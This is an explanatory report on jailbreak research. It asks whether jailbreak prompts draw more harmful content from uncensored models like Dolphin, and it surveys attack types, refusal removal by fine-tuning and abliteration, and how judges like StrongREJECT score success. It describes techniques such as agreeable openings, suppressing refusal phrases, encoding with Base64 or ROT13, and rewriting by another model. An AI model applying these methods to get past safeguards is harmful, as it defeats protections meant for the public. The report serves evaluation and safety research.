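# Whether jailbreak prompts draw more harmful content from uncensored open-source language models

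## Refusals, jailbreaks and uncensored models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) to help with a harmful task it would otherwise refuse. An uncensored model is one that has been altered after its original training, usually by someone other than its developer, so that it refuses much less. Both can produce answers the developer meant to withhold, but combining them does not necessarily produce more harmful content. The 2024 paper "A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" introduced StrongREJECT, a test of how useful jailbroken answers are, and reported that adding a jailbreak almost always lowered the score of Dolphin, an uncensored open model.

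### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge, some of it dangerous, but it continues a text instead of reliably answering a question. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Much of this is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of questions paired with answers. Eric Hartford, who builds open models, explained in *Uncensored Models* that when some of these answers are refusals, the model learns when to refuse and how to word it. Many early open chat models learned to refuse because their makers had collected the training answers from ChatGPT, which already refused some requests.

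The large laboratories add reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training shifts the model toward answers that score well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained its models to either answer a request in full or refuse it outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. The paper illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests to o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the same calculation about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. o3 answered the request written in dry engineering language and refused the other, which had slightly more suspicious wording. This kind of refusal depends on how a request is worded, and users can word the same request in many ways.

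For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score for the answer itself, so a seriously unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. The model can then give a harmless general answer where it would once have refused, though it still refuses requests that no safe answer could satisfy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a similar shift across recent research.

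Commercial services also run filters alongside the model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists real-time classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. Someone who runs an open model privately has no such filters unless they install their own, so the model's trained refusals are usually the only safeguard.

### What counts as a jailbreak

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, define a jailbreak as a strategy for prompting a model, or manipulating it in some other way, so that people can use it for harmful tasks "it would not assist with otherwise". This definition would include fine-tuning, and they do at one point call Dolphin "jailbroken" through fine-tuning. A narrower definition that covers only prompts is easier to reason with.

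Whether a prompt is a jailbreak depends on what the model would have done without it. A role-play prompt that gets GPT-4 to answer a question it would otherwise refuse may get nothing more from a model that already answers the question when asked directly.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt P′ in an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a prompt P, which asks for something the developer trained the model to avoid. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In experiments, P is usually a forbidden prompt, a test request that safety-trained models are expected to refuse.

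### Why jailbreaks work

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, and most later work starts from them. One is competing objectives. A safety-trained model has learned to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. For example, a prompt may ask for an answer that opens with cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, but a model that follows it has begun its answer with words that a refusal would very rarely follow in ordinary text.

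To check that the agreeable opening mattered, the researchers compared it with a plain greeting on 32 harmful prompts. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 22% of the prompts with the agreeable opening, 6% with the greeting and 3% with the bare request. The difference between the two openings is only about five answers (roughly seven against two), so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't settle it. A second comparison gave a clearer result. Instructions that ruled out the usual phrases of a refusal worked on 25% of the prompts, while the same instructions with their meaning reversed worked on none.

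Wei and colleagues' other explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities in areas where nobody taught it to refuse. Their most developed example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had evidently learned to read Base64 and answered 34% of the harmful prompts encoded in it. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an on-topic answer to only 3%, and 91% of its responses were neither a refusal nor an answer, because it could not make sense of the input. This is good evidence for the explanation, since the weakness appeared only in the model that could read Base64. It also shows that a jailbreak of this type requires a model capable enough to understand the prompt.

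Neither explanation is settled. Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude and acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the pair a prominent hypothesis and aims to refine it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers newer support for mismatched generalization, using combinations of techniques that the model could withstand individually. Both explanations describe ways around safety training, so neither gives a reason to expect much gain from jailbreaking an uncensored model that retains little of that training.

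### Types of jailbreak

Researchers classify jailbreaks in many ways, and their categories only partly overlap. Because this report considers answer quality as well as refusal, the most useful way to classify jailbreaks is by how they change the prompt.

Role-play puts the request inside a story or assigns the model a character. *JailBound* (2026) groups role-play with educational and administrative settings because each supplies a context in which the request seems acceptable. Other jailbreaks leave the request readable and specify how the answer must begin, which phrases it must avoid, or what format it must take, such as a poem, an encyclopedia article or structured data.

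Obfuscation disguises the request itself. The attacker may encode it, translate it into a language that is rare in the training data, or break it into fragments for the model to reassemble. Distraction surrounds the request with unrelated material, often a series of other tasks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) puts attacks that overload the model or misdirect its attention in one family, and encoding and obfuscation in another.

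Rewriting by another model is defined by how the prompt is produced, so the result may look like any of the types above. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes attacks in which a second language model drafts the prompt, paraphrases it, or refines it over several attempts. A good paraphrase may leave the request in ordinary prose, without a cipher or role-play.

Attackers also combine types of jailbreak. The strongest fixed combination that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 worked on 94% of the 32 prompts, far more than any of its component techniques did alone. Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, refused under every role-play attack they tested, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against role-play, but at least one other attack worked for each of the 32 prompts. Combining techniques can therefore help get past a safety-trained model's refusals, whatever the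 effect on the answer itself.

### How a model becomes uncensored

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) define uncensored models as those without proper content filtering or ethical safeguards. They found more than 11,000 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Their definition is broad enough to include some base models, which were never trained to refuse requests. In the narrower sense, an uncensored model is one that someone has deliberately altered to stop it from refusing, which can be done in a few ways.

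Hartford removes refusals and answers that seem biased from a set of training conversations, then fine-tunes a model on the rest. The model learns to act as an assistant without seeing examples of refusals. Fine-tuning on harmful examples goes further, because it also shows the model how to comply with requests that other models would refuse.

The newest way to remove refusals involves no further training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They found that refusal in each model depended on a single direction in its internal activity (a particular pattern across the numbers it computes while reading and writing). Erasing this direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests with little effect on other abilities, while adding it made the models refuse harmless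 requests too, including one about the health benefits of yoga. Hobbyists have since turned the finding into a common way of altering models, called abliteration. Others merge or compress existing uncensored models, and the resulting models generally lack the same refusals.

All of these methods change the model, whereas a jailbreak changes only the user's question. An uncensored model can therefore work from a plainly worded request without having to interpret a disguised one, though the alteration may have damaged the model in other ways.

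### Dolphin and its relatives

Hartford started Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, and said in announcing it that the training data had been filtered for "alignment, refusal, avoidance, and bias". The StrongREJECT experiments used Cognitive Computations' *dolphin-2.6-mixtral-8x7b* (2023), which is based on Mixtral 8x7B, an open model by the French company Mistral AI. Souly and colleagues describe it as a version of Mixtral trained to remove its safety fine-tuning. On the model card, Cognitive Computations wrote only that the model is based on Mixtral 8x7B and that the dataset had been filtered "to remove alignment and bias". If Dolphin was built from the base model, as the name suggests, it had little safety fine-tuning to remove, and it is more accurate to say that it was never trained to refuse.

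An "uncensored" model may still refuse some requests. In *Model is not uncensored*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, a user complained that a smaller Dolphin model had refused to answer a question about making an illegal drug. Hartford replied that "uncensored" meant only that the instruction data contained no refusals. He said that he could not undo the base model's biases and was unwilling to train on examples of unethical answers. Dolphin therefore still refuses some requests, which a jailbreak might get it to answer.

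Developers also make "helpful-only" versions of their own models, which lack the safeguards that lead a model to refuse. Anthropic, for example, used one to test whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign, a task that the finished model refuses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made a helpful-only version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0% while scores on a general science test stayed about the same, and OpenAI did not release the result. The same researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 to estimate the most that an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. This assumes that a jailbreak can get no more from a model than the model would provide if it did not refuse.

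### Willingness and answer quality

Souly and colleagues observe that a model gives useful information when it is both willing and able to do so. This can be made exact. Rate the usefulness of every response from 0 to 1, and count a refusal as 0. The average over a set of forbidden prompts is then

expected usefulness = willingness × answer quality

where willingness is the share of prompts that the model attempts and answer quality is the average usefulness of those attempts. Willingness in this sense is a frequency, with no claim about anything like a will inside the model.

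A low value of either factor, willingness or ability, can hide a high value of the other. On one set of written biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, so the score measured only its willingness. Wallace and colleagues then trained a private copy to comply and gave it further training in biology, and that copy scored above human experts. Some of the increase came from the extra biology training.

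In a hypothetical example, a jailbreak lowers answer quality from 0.8 to 0.5 in both a safety-trained model and an uncensored one.

| Model (invented figures) | Plain question | With the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 | 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.300 |
| Uncensored | 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.760 | 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.485 |

The jailbreak makes the safety-trained model almost nineteen times as useful to the attacker and the uncensored model more than a third less useful. Answer quality falls equally in both rows, but the uncensored model's willingness to answer starts at 0.95 and can rise by only about 5%. Any jailbreak that lowers that model's answer quality by more than 5% therefore leaves the user worse off than asking the plain question.

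A model's refusal rate and the average quality of its answers are not entirely independent. The few forbidden prompts that a safety-trained model answers without a jailbreak may well be the mildest or the easiest. If a jailbreak gets the model to answer harder prompts too, average quality can fall even though no single answer gets worse. An uncensored model attempts nearly the same prompts with or without a jailbreak, so a fall in its average quality is much harder to explain by a change in which prompts it answered.

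## How harmful output is scored when a model rarely refuses

Most jailbreak studies report an attack success rate, and many have counted any response other than a refusal as a success. This works tolerably for a safety-trained model, whose rate starts near 0% and can rise a lot. An uncensored model already attempts nearly every prompt, so its rate barely changes, even if the jailbreak turns good answers into nonsense. Almost any real difference between its answers to the plain question and the jailbroken one will therefore be in their quality, which is much harder to score than a refusal.

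### Choosing the questions

A quality score means little unless the question has a good answer. Souly and colleagues found that many forbidden prompts in earlier test sets don't have one. One prompt asked whether the user's symptoms meant cancer, without listing any symptoms. Another asked for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model has presumably never seen. Some prompts were not really forbidden, such as one about cannabis edibles that GPT-4 readily answered. AdvBench, a popular set of 520 prompts written by a language model, contains 24 requests for bomb-making instructions, so that topic alone makes up nearly 5% of the test.

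StrongREJECT contains 313 prompts, about 70% of them new. They cover six categories that the major providers all prohibit: illegal goods and services, non-violent crime, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. Each prompt had to differ from the others, be detailed enough for a person to grade the answers easily, and be simple enough for a moderately capable model to answer. The researchers tested candidate prompts on nine popular chat models to remove those that the models would answer without a jailbreak. They kept only questions that a non-expert with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing a model's answers would reveal little.

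For an uncensored model, the most important of these requirements is that the model can answer the question. If it would fail the plain question anyway, there is no good answer for a jailbreak to make worse. However, the one-hour rule keeps the questions fairly easy, so a model might lose some ability and still answer them well, and the results provide little evidence about tasks that need expertise.

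### Refusal phrases, classifiers and graded judges

The cheapest way to score responses is to have a program search each one for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and count the jailbreak as a success if it finds none. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this method inexpensive and fully reproducible but a weak guide to whether the model has complied. Souly and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The published example broke off after a few lines. In the full responses they obtained, GPT-4 did not refuse, but its advice was too vague to be useful.

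Other researchers have used filters built to detect toxic or prohibited text. These filters respond to a text's wording, which is a poor guide to whether the text answers the question. A model can write abusive text that helps no one, or give dangerous instructions in neutral language.

HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, scores responses with a version of Meta's Llama 2 fine-tuned as a yes/no classifier. The classifier takes a description of the harmful behaviour and a response, and labels whether the response is an example of that behaviour. Barely adequate and thorough answers both count as "yes", so a jailbreak could make answers noticeably worse without changing many verdicts.

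A graded judge is usually a general-purpose language model given written instructions and a rating scale. Some early versions rated how harmful a response was or how badly it broke the developer's rules, and an offensive but useless response can score high on either measure. StrongREJECT is meant to measure how much the response would help the person asking.

### The StrongREJECT score

The judge, GPT-4o-mini in the published experiments, receives the original forbidden prompt and the response. It writes out some reasoning, then decides whether the model refused (0 for no, 1 for yes) and rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. A program rescales the two ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculates:

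score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Suppose the model does not refuse, and the judge rates its answer 3 for being specific and 4 for being convincing. Subtracting 1 from each rating and dividing by 4 rescales them to 0.5 and 0.75. The score is (1 − 0) × (0.5 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625, where the 0 means that the model did not refuse. A refusal scores 0 whatever the other ratings are, and so does an attempted answer with the lowest rating on both scales. A response can receive only nine scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125.

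Souly and colleagues chose the two scales by experiment. They had a judge rate responses to 15 prompts on ten qualities, which included "harmful", "articulate" and "comprehensive" but not accuracy. "Specific" and "convincing" most consistently predicted the researchers' own scores for the responses.

For the refusal question, the judge is told to record a refusal if nothing in the response is relevant to the request, or if the response gives no specific help. This makes sense for the overall score, since such a response is worthless to the user, but it can mislead anyone studying an uncensored model. If a jailbreak confuses the model and it writes about something else, the judge records a refusal, so a sharp drop in answer quality looks like a drop in willingness to answer.

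### How closely judges agree with human raters

To test the judges, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate responses from 1 to 5 as if they were malicious users who wanted the task done. The raters had to check factual claims with a web search, lower the score for errors, and ignore disclaimers that left the content intact. They rated 1,361 responses to 60 of the prompts, under 17 jailbreaks, until the $2,500 budget ran out. The researchers treated the median of the five ratings as the correct score for each response.

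The researchers first planned to use only GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. A preliminary look showed that few of the jailbreaks worked on these models, so most responses would have deserved a score near zero, and a judge that scored everything zero would have seemed accurate. They added Dolphin because it often gave detailed harmful answers, which let them check that a judge could recognize such answers.

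| Judge | Bias | Average error, all responses | Average error, responses humans scored above 0 | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| GPT-4 rating of harmfulness | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 | 0.157 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

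Bias is the judge's score minus the human score, averaged over all responses, so a positive figure means the judge's scores were too high overall. The last column compares how the judge and the humans ranked the jailbreaks used on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

Keyword matching overstated success by almost half the scale. It also ranked the jailbreaks partly in reverse, since those that best avoided refusal phrases tended to be the ones humans found less useful. HarmBench was nearly as accurate as StrongREJECT, so a yes/no verdict can work well if it measures the right thing. StrongREJECT's ranking agreed closely with the human ranking (above 0.84) when the researchers used only Dolphin's responses, which is the most relevant check for an uncensored model.

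A model that rarely refuses mostly produces responses with some value, so StrongREJECT's error on those responses matters more here than its tiny overall bias. StrongREJECT's average error on them was 0.196, more than twice its overall error. Much of its accuracy came from recognizing worthless responses, which it scored 0.039 on average. Averaging over hundreds of prompts evens out random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a consistent tendency to favour one style of answer.

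Both judges did worse in a later comparison. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five jailbreaks on four models with 200 AdvBench prompts, and five graduate students decided by majority vote which attempts had succeeded. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and jailbreak, the success rate was 11% according to the students, 70% by keyword matching, 36% by HarmBench and 21% by StrongREJECT. The students counted an attempt as successful only if the output gave detailed and accurate guidance, so part of the gap reflects their stricter definition of success.

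The language model that applies a rubric can matter as much as the rubric. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, built a judge that first extracts the parts of a response relevant to the original question, leaving out any story, code or filler that the jailbreak added. They tested it on 330 responses from GPT-4o mini after removing explicit refusals, so the set is a fair approximation of an uncensored model's output. JailMeter matched the human labels on 97% of the responses and StrongREJECT on 81%. But only 73 of the 330 were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that labelled every response a failure would have matched 78%. StrongREJECT identified only about a quarter of the 73.

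Mu then applied the StrongREJECT rubric to the same 330 responses and got 93% agreement. Huang and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but Mu used an uncensored model to reduce the risk that the judge would refuse to deal with harmful text. A StrongREJECT score is therefore hard to interpret unless the study names the model that produced it. In Mu's comparison of six judges, only JADES beat StrongREJECT. JADES breaks each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. The human labels in the JailMeter set record whether an answer was complete, clear and on topic, but not whether it was true.

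### One jailbreak, two opposite results

The choice of judge can reverse a study's conclusion. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight jailbreaks on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench prompts and three ways of scoring. One of the jailbreaks translated each request into languages that are rare in training data. Keyword matching counted it as successful in 144 of the 150 combinations of prompt and model, or 96.0%. A fine-tuned classifier counted 94. A Qwen3 model following the StrongREJECT instructions counted 4, or 2.7%. The translation attack thus ranked first of the eight by keywords and last by StrongREJECT-style scoring. (The 2.7% is the share of cases in which the best of four responses, one per language, scored above 0.5. It is not an average score.)

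The researchers read the final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain neither a refusal phrase nor an answer.

Vicuna is the model in this study that most resembles an uncensored one, because it answered some of the requests without any jailbreak. Plain requests succeeded 30% of the time by keywords and 24% by StrongREJECT-style scoring. The translation jailbreak raised the keyword figure to 100% but lowered the StrongREJECT-style figure to 6%, even though it had four attempts per request and the plain wording had one. The drop from 24% to 6% rests on 12 successes against 3, and the researchers had not checked their Qwen3 judge against independent human labels. But a model that repeats the question has not answered it, so the direction of the result is easy to believe.

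The judges differed in more than strictness. A role-play jailbreak built on nested fiction had no successes according to the classifier, but 56 out of 150 under StrongREJECT-style scoring. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount cannot correct for differences like these.

The jailbreak rankings also changed with the number of attempts allowed. On Vicuna, a jailbreak that repeatedly rewrote the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 responses per request, while the nested-fiction prompt succeeded 32% of the time with a single response. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both at most five responses, the success rate fell to 16% for rewriting and rose to 66% for nested fiction. Rewriting also went from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

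Retrying helps even when the prompt gets no better. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for 90. A judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed responses as successful, and its mistakes are independent, it will record at least one success within 50 attempts for about 39.5% of prompts, even when every response has failed.

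Nguyen and colleagues found that retrying alone raised the success rate of plain requests to Llama 2. When they sent each request once, none succeeded under any of the three scoring methods. When they sent each one a hundred times, unchanged, the success rate was 100% by keyword scoring, 50% by StrongREJECT-style scoring, and about 42% by an informal reading of the responses. A study that compares the best of several jailbroken answers with one plain answer may therefore credit the jailbreak with a gain that comes from retrying. This could easily happen with an uncensored model, whose answers vary in quality from one attempt to the next.

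### Convincing but wrong answers

The most serious limit of these scores is that a judge can give a high score to a convincing but wrong answer. The StrongREJECT instructions require the judge to mention an answer's errors in its reasoning, but neither of the two ratings measures accuracy. The judge must also choose the higher rating when in doubt, and it has no means of looking anything up. An invented detail can make an answer seem more specific. The human raters did check facts, and the judge's average score was still close to theirs, which suggests that the problem was modest on StrongREJECT's fairly easy questions. It could be larger on subjects where the judge has little knowledge.

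Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations, meaning content the model made up. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies in *GuidedBench* and concluded that evaluations lacked criteria specific to each question. Without such criteria, a judge must rely mostly on its own knowledge and how the answer reads.

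Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, describe a "hallucination loop" in which a jailbroken model invents an answer and a judge that cannot detect the fabrication accepts it. To test for this, they wrote 50 harmful questions with factual answers, then replaced more and more of the facts with fabrications while keeping the malicious tone. They scored the answers with five published judge prompts, not including StrongREJECT, and ran each prompt on four language models. When no true content remained, the judges still rated more than 80% of the answers successful in 13 of the 20 combinations. One prompt accepted at least 98% on every model. Another accepted between 0% and 60%, depending on the model, so the failure is common but avoidable.

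*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 154 responses in which models gave a deliberately flawed answer instead of refusing. StrongREJECT classified 95.5% of these as successful jailbreaks. A simpler language-model judge accepted 57.8%, and giving it web search made almost no difference. The researchers' own judge, SEAV, splits an answer into steps, checks each one by web search, and checks that they come in a workable order. It still accepted 42.2%. Nobody had confirmed that each answer was wrong, so some of the acceptances may be correct, and the large gap between judges is stronger evidence than any single percentage.

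A second test by Wu and colleagues avoids this uncertainty. They took 137 ordinary how-to guides and rearranged the steps, without rewording them, so that at least one came before a step it depended on. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on 1.5% of the guides it had accepted in their original order, and SEAV changed its verdict on 61.0% of those it had accepted. If a jailbreak left a model fluent but muddled the order of steps in its instructions, the StrongREJECT score would hardly change.

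Judges can also compare a response with a reference answer. For each question, Liu and colleagues had a language model list the main points a full answer should contain. Their judge uses this list to sort responses into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and successes. On average, it rated about 10% of responses as successes, close to the students' 11%. Without the references, it rated 18.5% as successes.

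A model wrote the references too, so this approach can miss a mistake that appears in both the reference and the response. Liu and colleagues found few incorrect answers and many unhelpful ones. Wu and colleagues used web searches and rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the successes they re-examined from three of four public benchmarks. The two studies used different prompts and definitions, so the true share of wrong answers is unclear.

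Accuracy matters less for some kinds of harm. Nguyen and colleagues note that harassment does its damage through the text itself, while instructions for a harmful activity may have to be correct to be useful. Disinformation is meant to be false, so it makes sense to measure whether it is "convincing". Convincing errors are mainly a problem when the request is for instructions or facts.

When researchers compare two prompts on the same model, a judge's errors cancel out if they affect both sets of answers equally, but not if the jailbreak changes an answer's style and accuracy in different ways. A prompt that makes the model sound confident while making more mistakes will hide the loss of quality. If a prompt forces the answer into an awkward format, the judge may mark it down as unconvincing even though the information is intact. StrongREJECT instructed human raters to overlook unusual formatting,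 but its rubric for the judge doesn't include this instruction. Researchers can avoid this kind of judgment by asking harmless questions with known answers, though these measure harmful use only indirectly.

### A minimum design for an uncensored model

In a useful experiment on an uncensored model, researchers ask every question both plainly and with the jailbreak. They keep the model, its settings and the number of attempts the same, and have one judge score the quality of all the answers. For questions that call for facts or instructions, they should also check a sample of answers for accuracy.

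Using the same questions for plain and jailbroken prompts lets researchers subtract one score from the other for each question, so that differences in difficulty cancel. Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 prompts are enough to estimate an average score to within about 0.046, with 90% confidence, in the worst case. If the plain and jailbroken prompts used separate sets of that size, the difference between the two averages could be uncertain by about 0.065 (0.046 × √2). Matching the questions usually makes the estimated difference more precise.

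The study should report refusals separately, because an average score can hide two changes that offset each other. For example, a model might answer 75% of the prompts with an average quality of 0.80, for an overall score of 0.60. If a jailbreak made it answer all of them with an average quality of 0.60, the overall score would still be 0.60, even though refusals had disappeared and answer quality had fallen by a quarter.

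The refusal count should include only explicit refusals, with irrelevant and useless answers each counted separately, as in Liu and colleagues' five categories. StrongREJECT's refusal label is too broad for this purpose. The fairest comparison of quality uses only the prompts that the model attempted both with and without the jailbreak, so that a change in which prompts it answers is not mistaken for a change in quality.

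## The experiments on Dolphin

Souly and colleagues tested Dolphin twice and made different claims in the two versions of their paper. In the February 2024 version, a workshop paper at the ICLR conference, they reported that jailbreaks can make it "harder" to get harmful answers from an uncensored model. In the August 2024 version, published at the NeurIPS conference, they claimed more broadly that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable. The February experiment compared each jailbreak with the plain question, while the main August result came from comparing jailbreaks with one another.

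### Dolphin's score under each jailbreak

In February, Souly and colleagues gave four models 346 forbidden prompts, using each of 27 jailbreaks. Three of the models were safety-trained (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B), and the fourth was Dolphin. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 and cut off every response at 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. GPT-4 scored the responses using an early version of the StrongREJECT instructions.

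Without a jailbreak, Dolphin averaged 0.78. If it refused nothing, that corresponds to an average rating of about 4.1 out of 5 for being specific and convincing. Souly and colleagues also gave its average under each jailbreak, including these:

| What the jailbreak does | Dolphin's score | Change from the plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns the model a role-play character | 0.83 | +0.05 |
| Asks for an agreeable opening | 0.83 | +0.05 |
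| Rules out the usual phrases of a refusal | 0.74 | −0.04 |
| Asks for an encyclopedia article | 0.69 | −0.09 |
| Asks for poems along with the answer | 0.51 | −0.27 |
| Surrounds the request with unrelated writing tasks | 0.20 | −0.58 |
| Encodes the request with ROT13, a simple letter-shifting cipher | 0 | −0.78 |
| Translates the request into Zulu | 0 | −0.78 |

Base64 also brought the score down to nearly 0. The paper's summary was that adding a jailbreak "almost always hurts performance" on Dolphin.

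The smallest changes in the table could be due to chance. If each average came from a separate set of 346 prompts, the difference between two averages near 0.8 would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.06. Using the same prompts for both probably narrows that margin, but two gains of 0.05 among 27 jailbreaks are still weak evidence that any of them helped. The loss from the poem format is more than four times the 0.06 margin, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

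Sample responses in the appendix illustrate scores near zero. Given a question in Base64, Dolphin named the wrong cipher and "decoded" the text as the typing exercise about a quick brown fox. It often produced this sentence regardless of the encoded text. Given the same question in Zulu, it repeated one meaningless sentence with small variations until the response ended.

Souly and colleagues attributed these scores to Dolphin's inability to understand the encodings. That explanation fits the Base64 and Zulu samples, but the ROT13 sample is less clear. It was ungrammatical and useless, but it contained several phrases from the original question, so Dolphin had apparently decoded part of the question.

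"Almost always" also depends on which jailbreaks the researchers included. They classed 13 as obfuscation, three of which were combinations that included Base64. A model that can't read Base64 will fail on those three and on the plain Base64 jailbreak for the same reason, so counting them as four separate cases of harm exaggerates the evidence.

The poem and encyclopedia formats are more informative because the researchers found Dolphin "clearly capable" of interpreting those prompts and trying to comply. Even so, its answers were often worse. The score fell by about 12% for encyclopedia articles and 35% for poems, relative to the plain question.

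### The August experiment

By August, Souly and colleagues had revised the questions, the judge's instructions and the list of jailbreaks, so the scores in the two versions are not directly comparable. They now had 313 forbidden prompts and 37 jailbreaks, including several new ones in which another language model rewrites the request.

The researchers wanted to explain why so many published jailbreaks scored well under other judges but poorly under StrongREJECT. They suspected that jailbreaks make a model more likely to answer but less able to answer well. A safety-trained model's score reflects both effects. Dolphin already answers forbidden prompts, so they reasoned that a jailbreak could not change whether it answered, and that any change in its score must come from a change in its ability.

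The researchers plotted each jailbreak on a graph. The horizontal axis showed the share of responses that were not refusals, averaged over GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. The vertical axis showed Dolphin's StrongREJECT score under the same jailbreak. Jailbreaks that were better at avoiding refusals in these three safety-trained models tended to give Dolphin lower scores.

To show that jailbreaks make Dolphin worse, the researchers need to compare its score under each jailbreak with its score on the plain questions. The February paper reports this comparison. A downward slope alone is not enough, because Dolphin's scores could fall from left to right even if all of them were higher than its score on the plain questions.

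The pattern was also only a tendency, as getting past safety training didn't always make the answers much worse. The August paper singles out two families of jailbreak as effective against safety-trained models. Both use another language model to rewrite the request, and both overcame refusals while still drawing useful answers.

### Did Dolphin refuse anything?

The researchers assume that Dolphin's willingness to answer stays the same, but in their February paper they wrote only that it "usually" answers. Dolphin's developer evidently saw being uncensored as a matter of degree. On the model card, Cognitive Computations called Dolphin "very obedient" but warned that users might still need to encourage it through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. In *dolphin-mixtral-8x7b*, Hartford described the previous release as "quite uncensored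 out of the gate" and wrote a system prompt to maximize the effect.

The experiments may have left out the developer's system prompt, which encourages Dolphin to comply. Souly and colleagues mention a default system prompt that only tells the model it is a helpful assistant. If they used it with Dolphin, the model probably refused some requests that it would have answered with the developer's prompt.

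The choice of questions could have added a few more refusals. The researchers screened the August prompts with nine models, including Mixtral 8x7B, a close relative of Dolphin, so the final questions were ones that Mixtral tended to refuse.

Dolphin's plain responses averaged 0.78 in the February scores, so the judge can have marked at most 22% of them as refusals, because no answer can score above 1. If the two small gains came entirely from overcoming refusals, with no change in the quality of the answers, Dolphin must have refused at least about 6% of the plain questions (1 − 0.78/0.83). This explanation is plausible because both jailbreaks discourage refusals and leave the request readable, but the gains may not be real.

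Dolphin's remaining refusals complicate the reasoning, but if a jailbreak reduced refusals and still lowered the score, the drop in score understates the loss of answer quality. Suppose Dolphin attempted 92% of the plain questions with an average quality of 0.85, which gives the observed score of 0.78. If the poem format then got it to attempt every question, its score of 0.51 would mean that answer quality had fallen by 0.34, while the score fell by only 0.27.

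The assumption would be a bigger problem if some jailbreaks made Dolphin refuse more often. This could happen if a prompt resembled text that came before refusals in the training data. But to account for the whole loss under the poem format, Dolphin would have had to refuse about 35% of the questions it had answered when asked plainly. Asking for poems seems unlikely to do that. A count of Dolphin's explicit refusals under each jailbreak would show whether refusals increased, but the judge's refusal label is too broad for this purpose.

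### Could the judge read the answers?

Some jailbreaks ask the model to encode its answer or put it in an unusual format. If the judge could not read Base64, it would give a low score to a good answer that a user could decode in seconds.

This probably explains little of the February result. The judge was GPT-4, and the appendix includes examples in which GPT-4 decoded Base64 responses while using another team's scoring instructions. The garbled samples from Dolphin also deserved their low scores. For the August paper, the researchers told human raters to decode Base64 answers before grading them, and the judge's ranking of jailbreaks on Dolphin still closely matched theirs.

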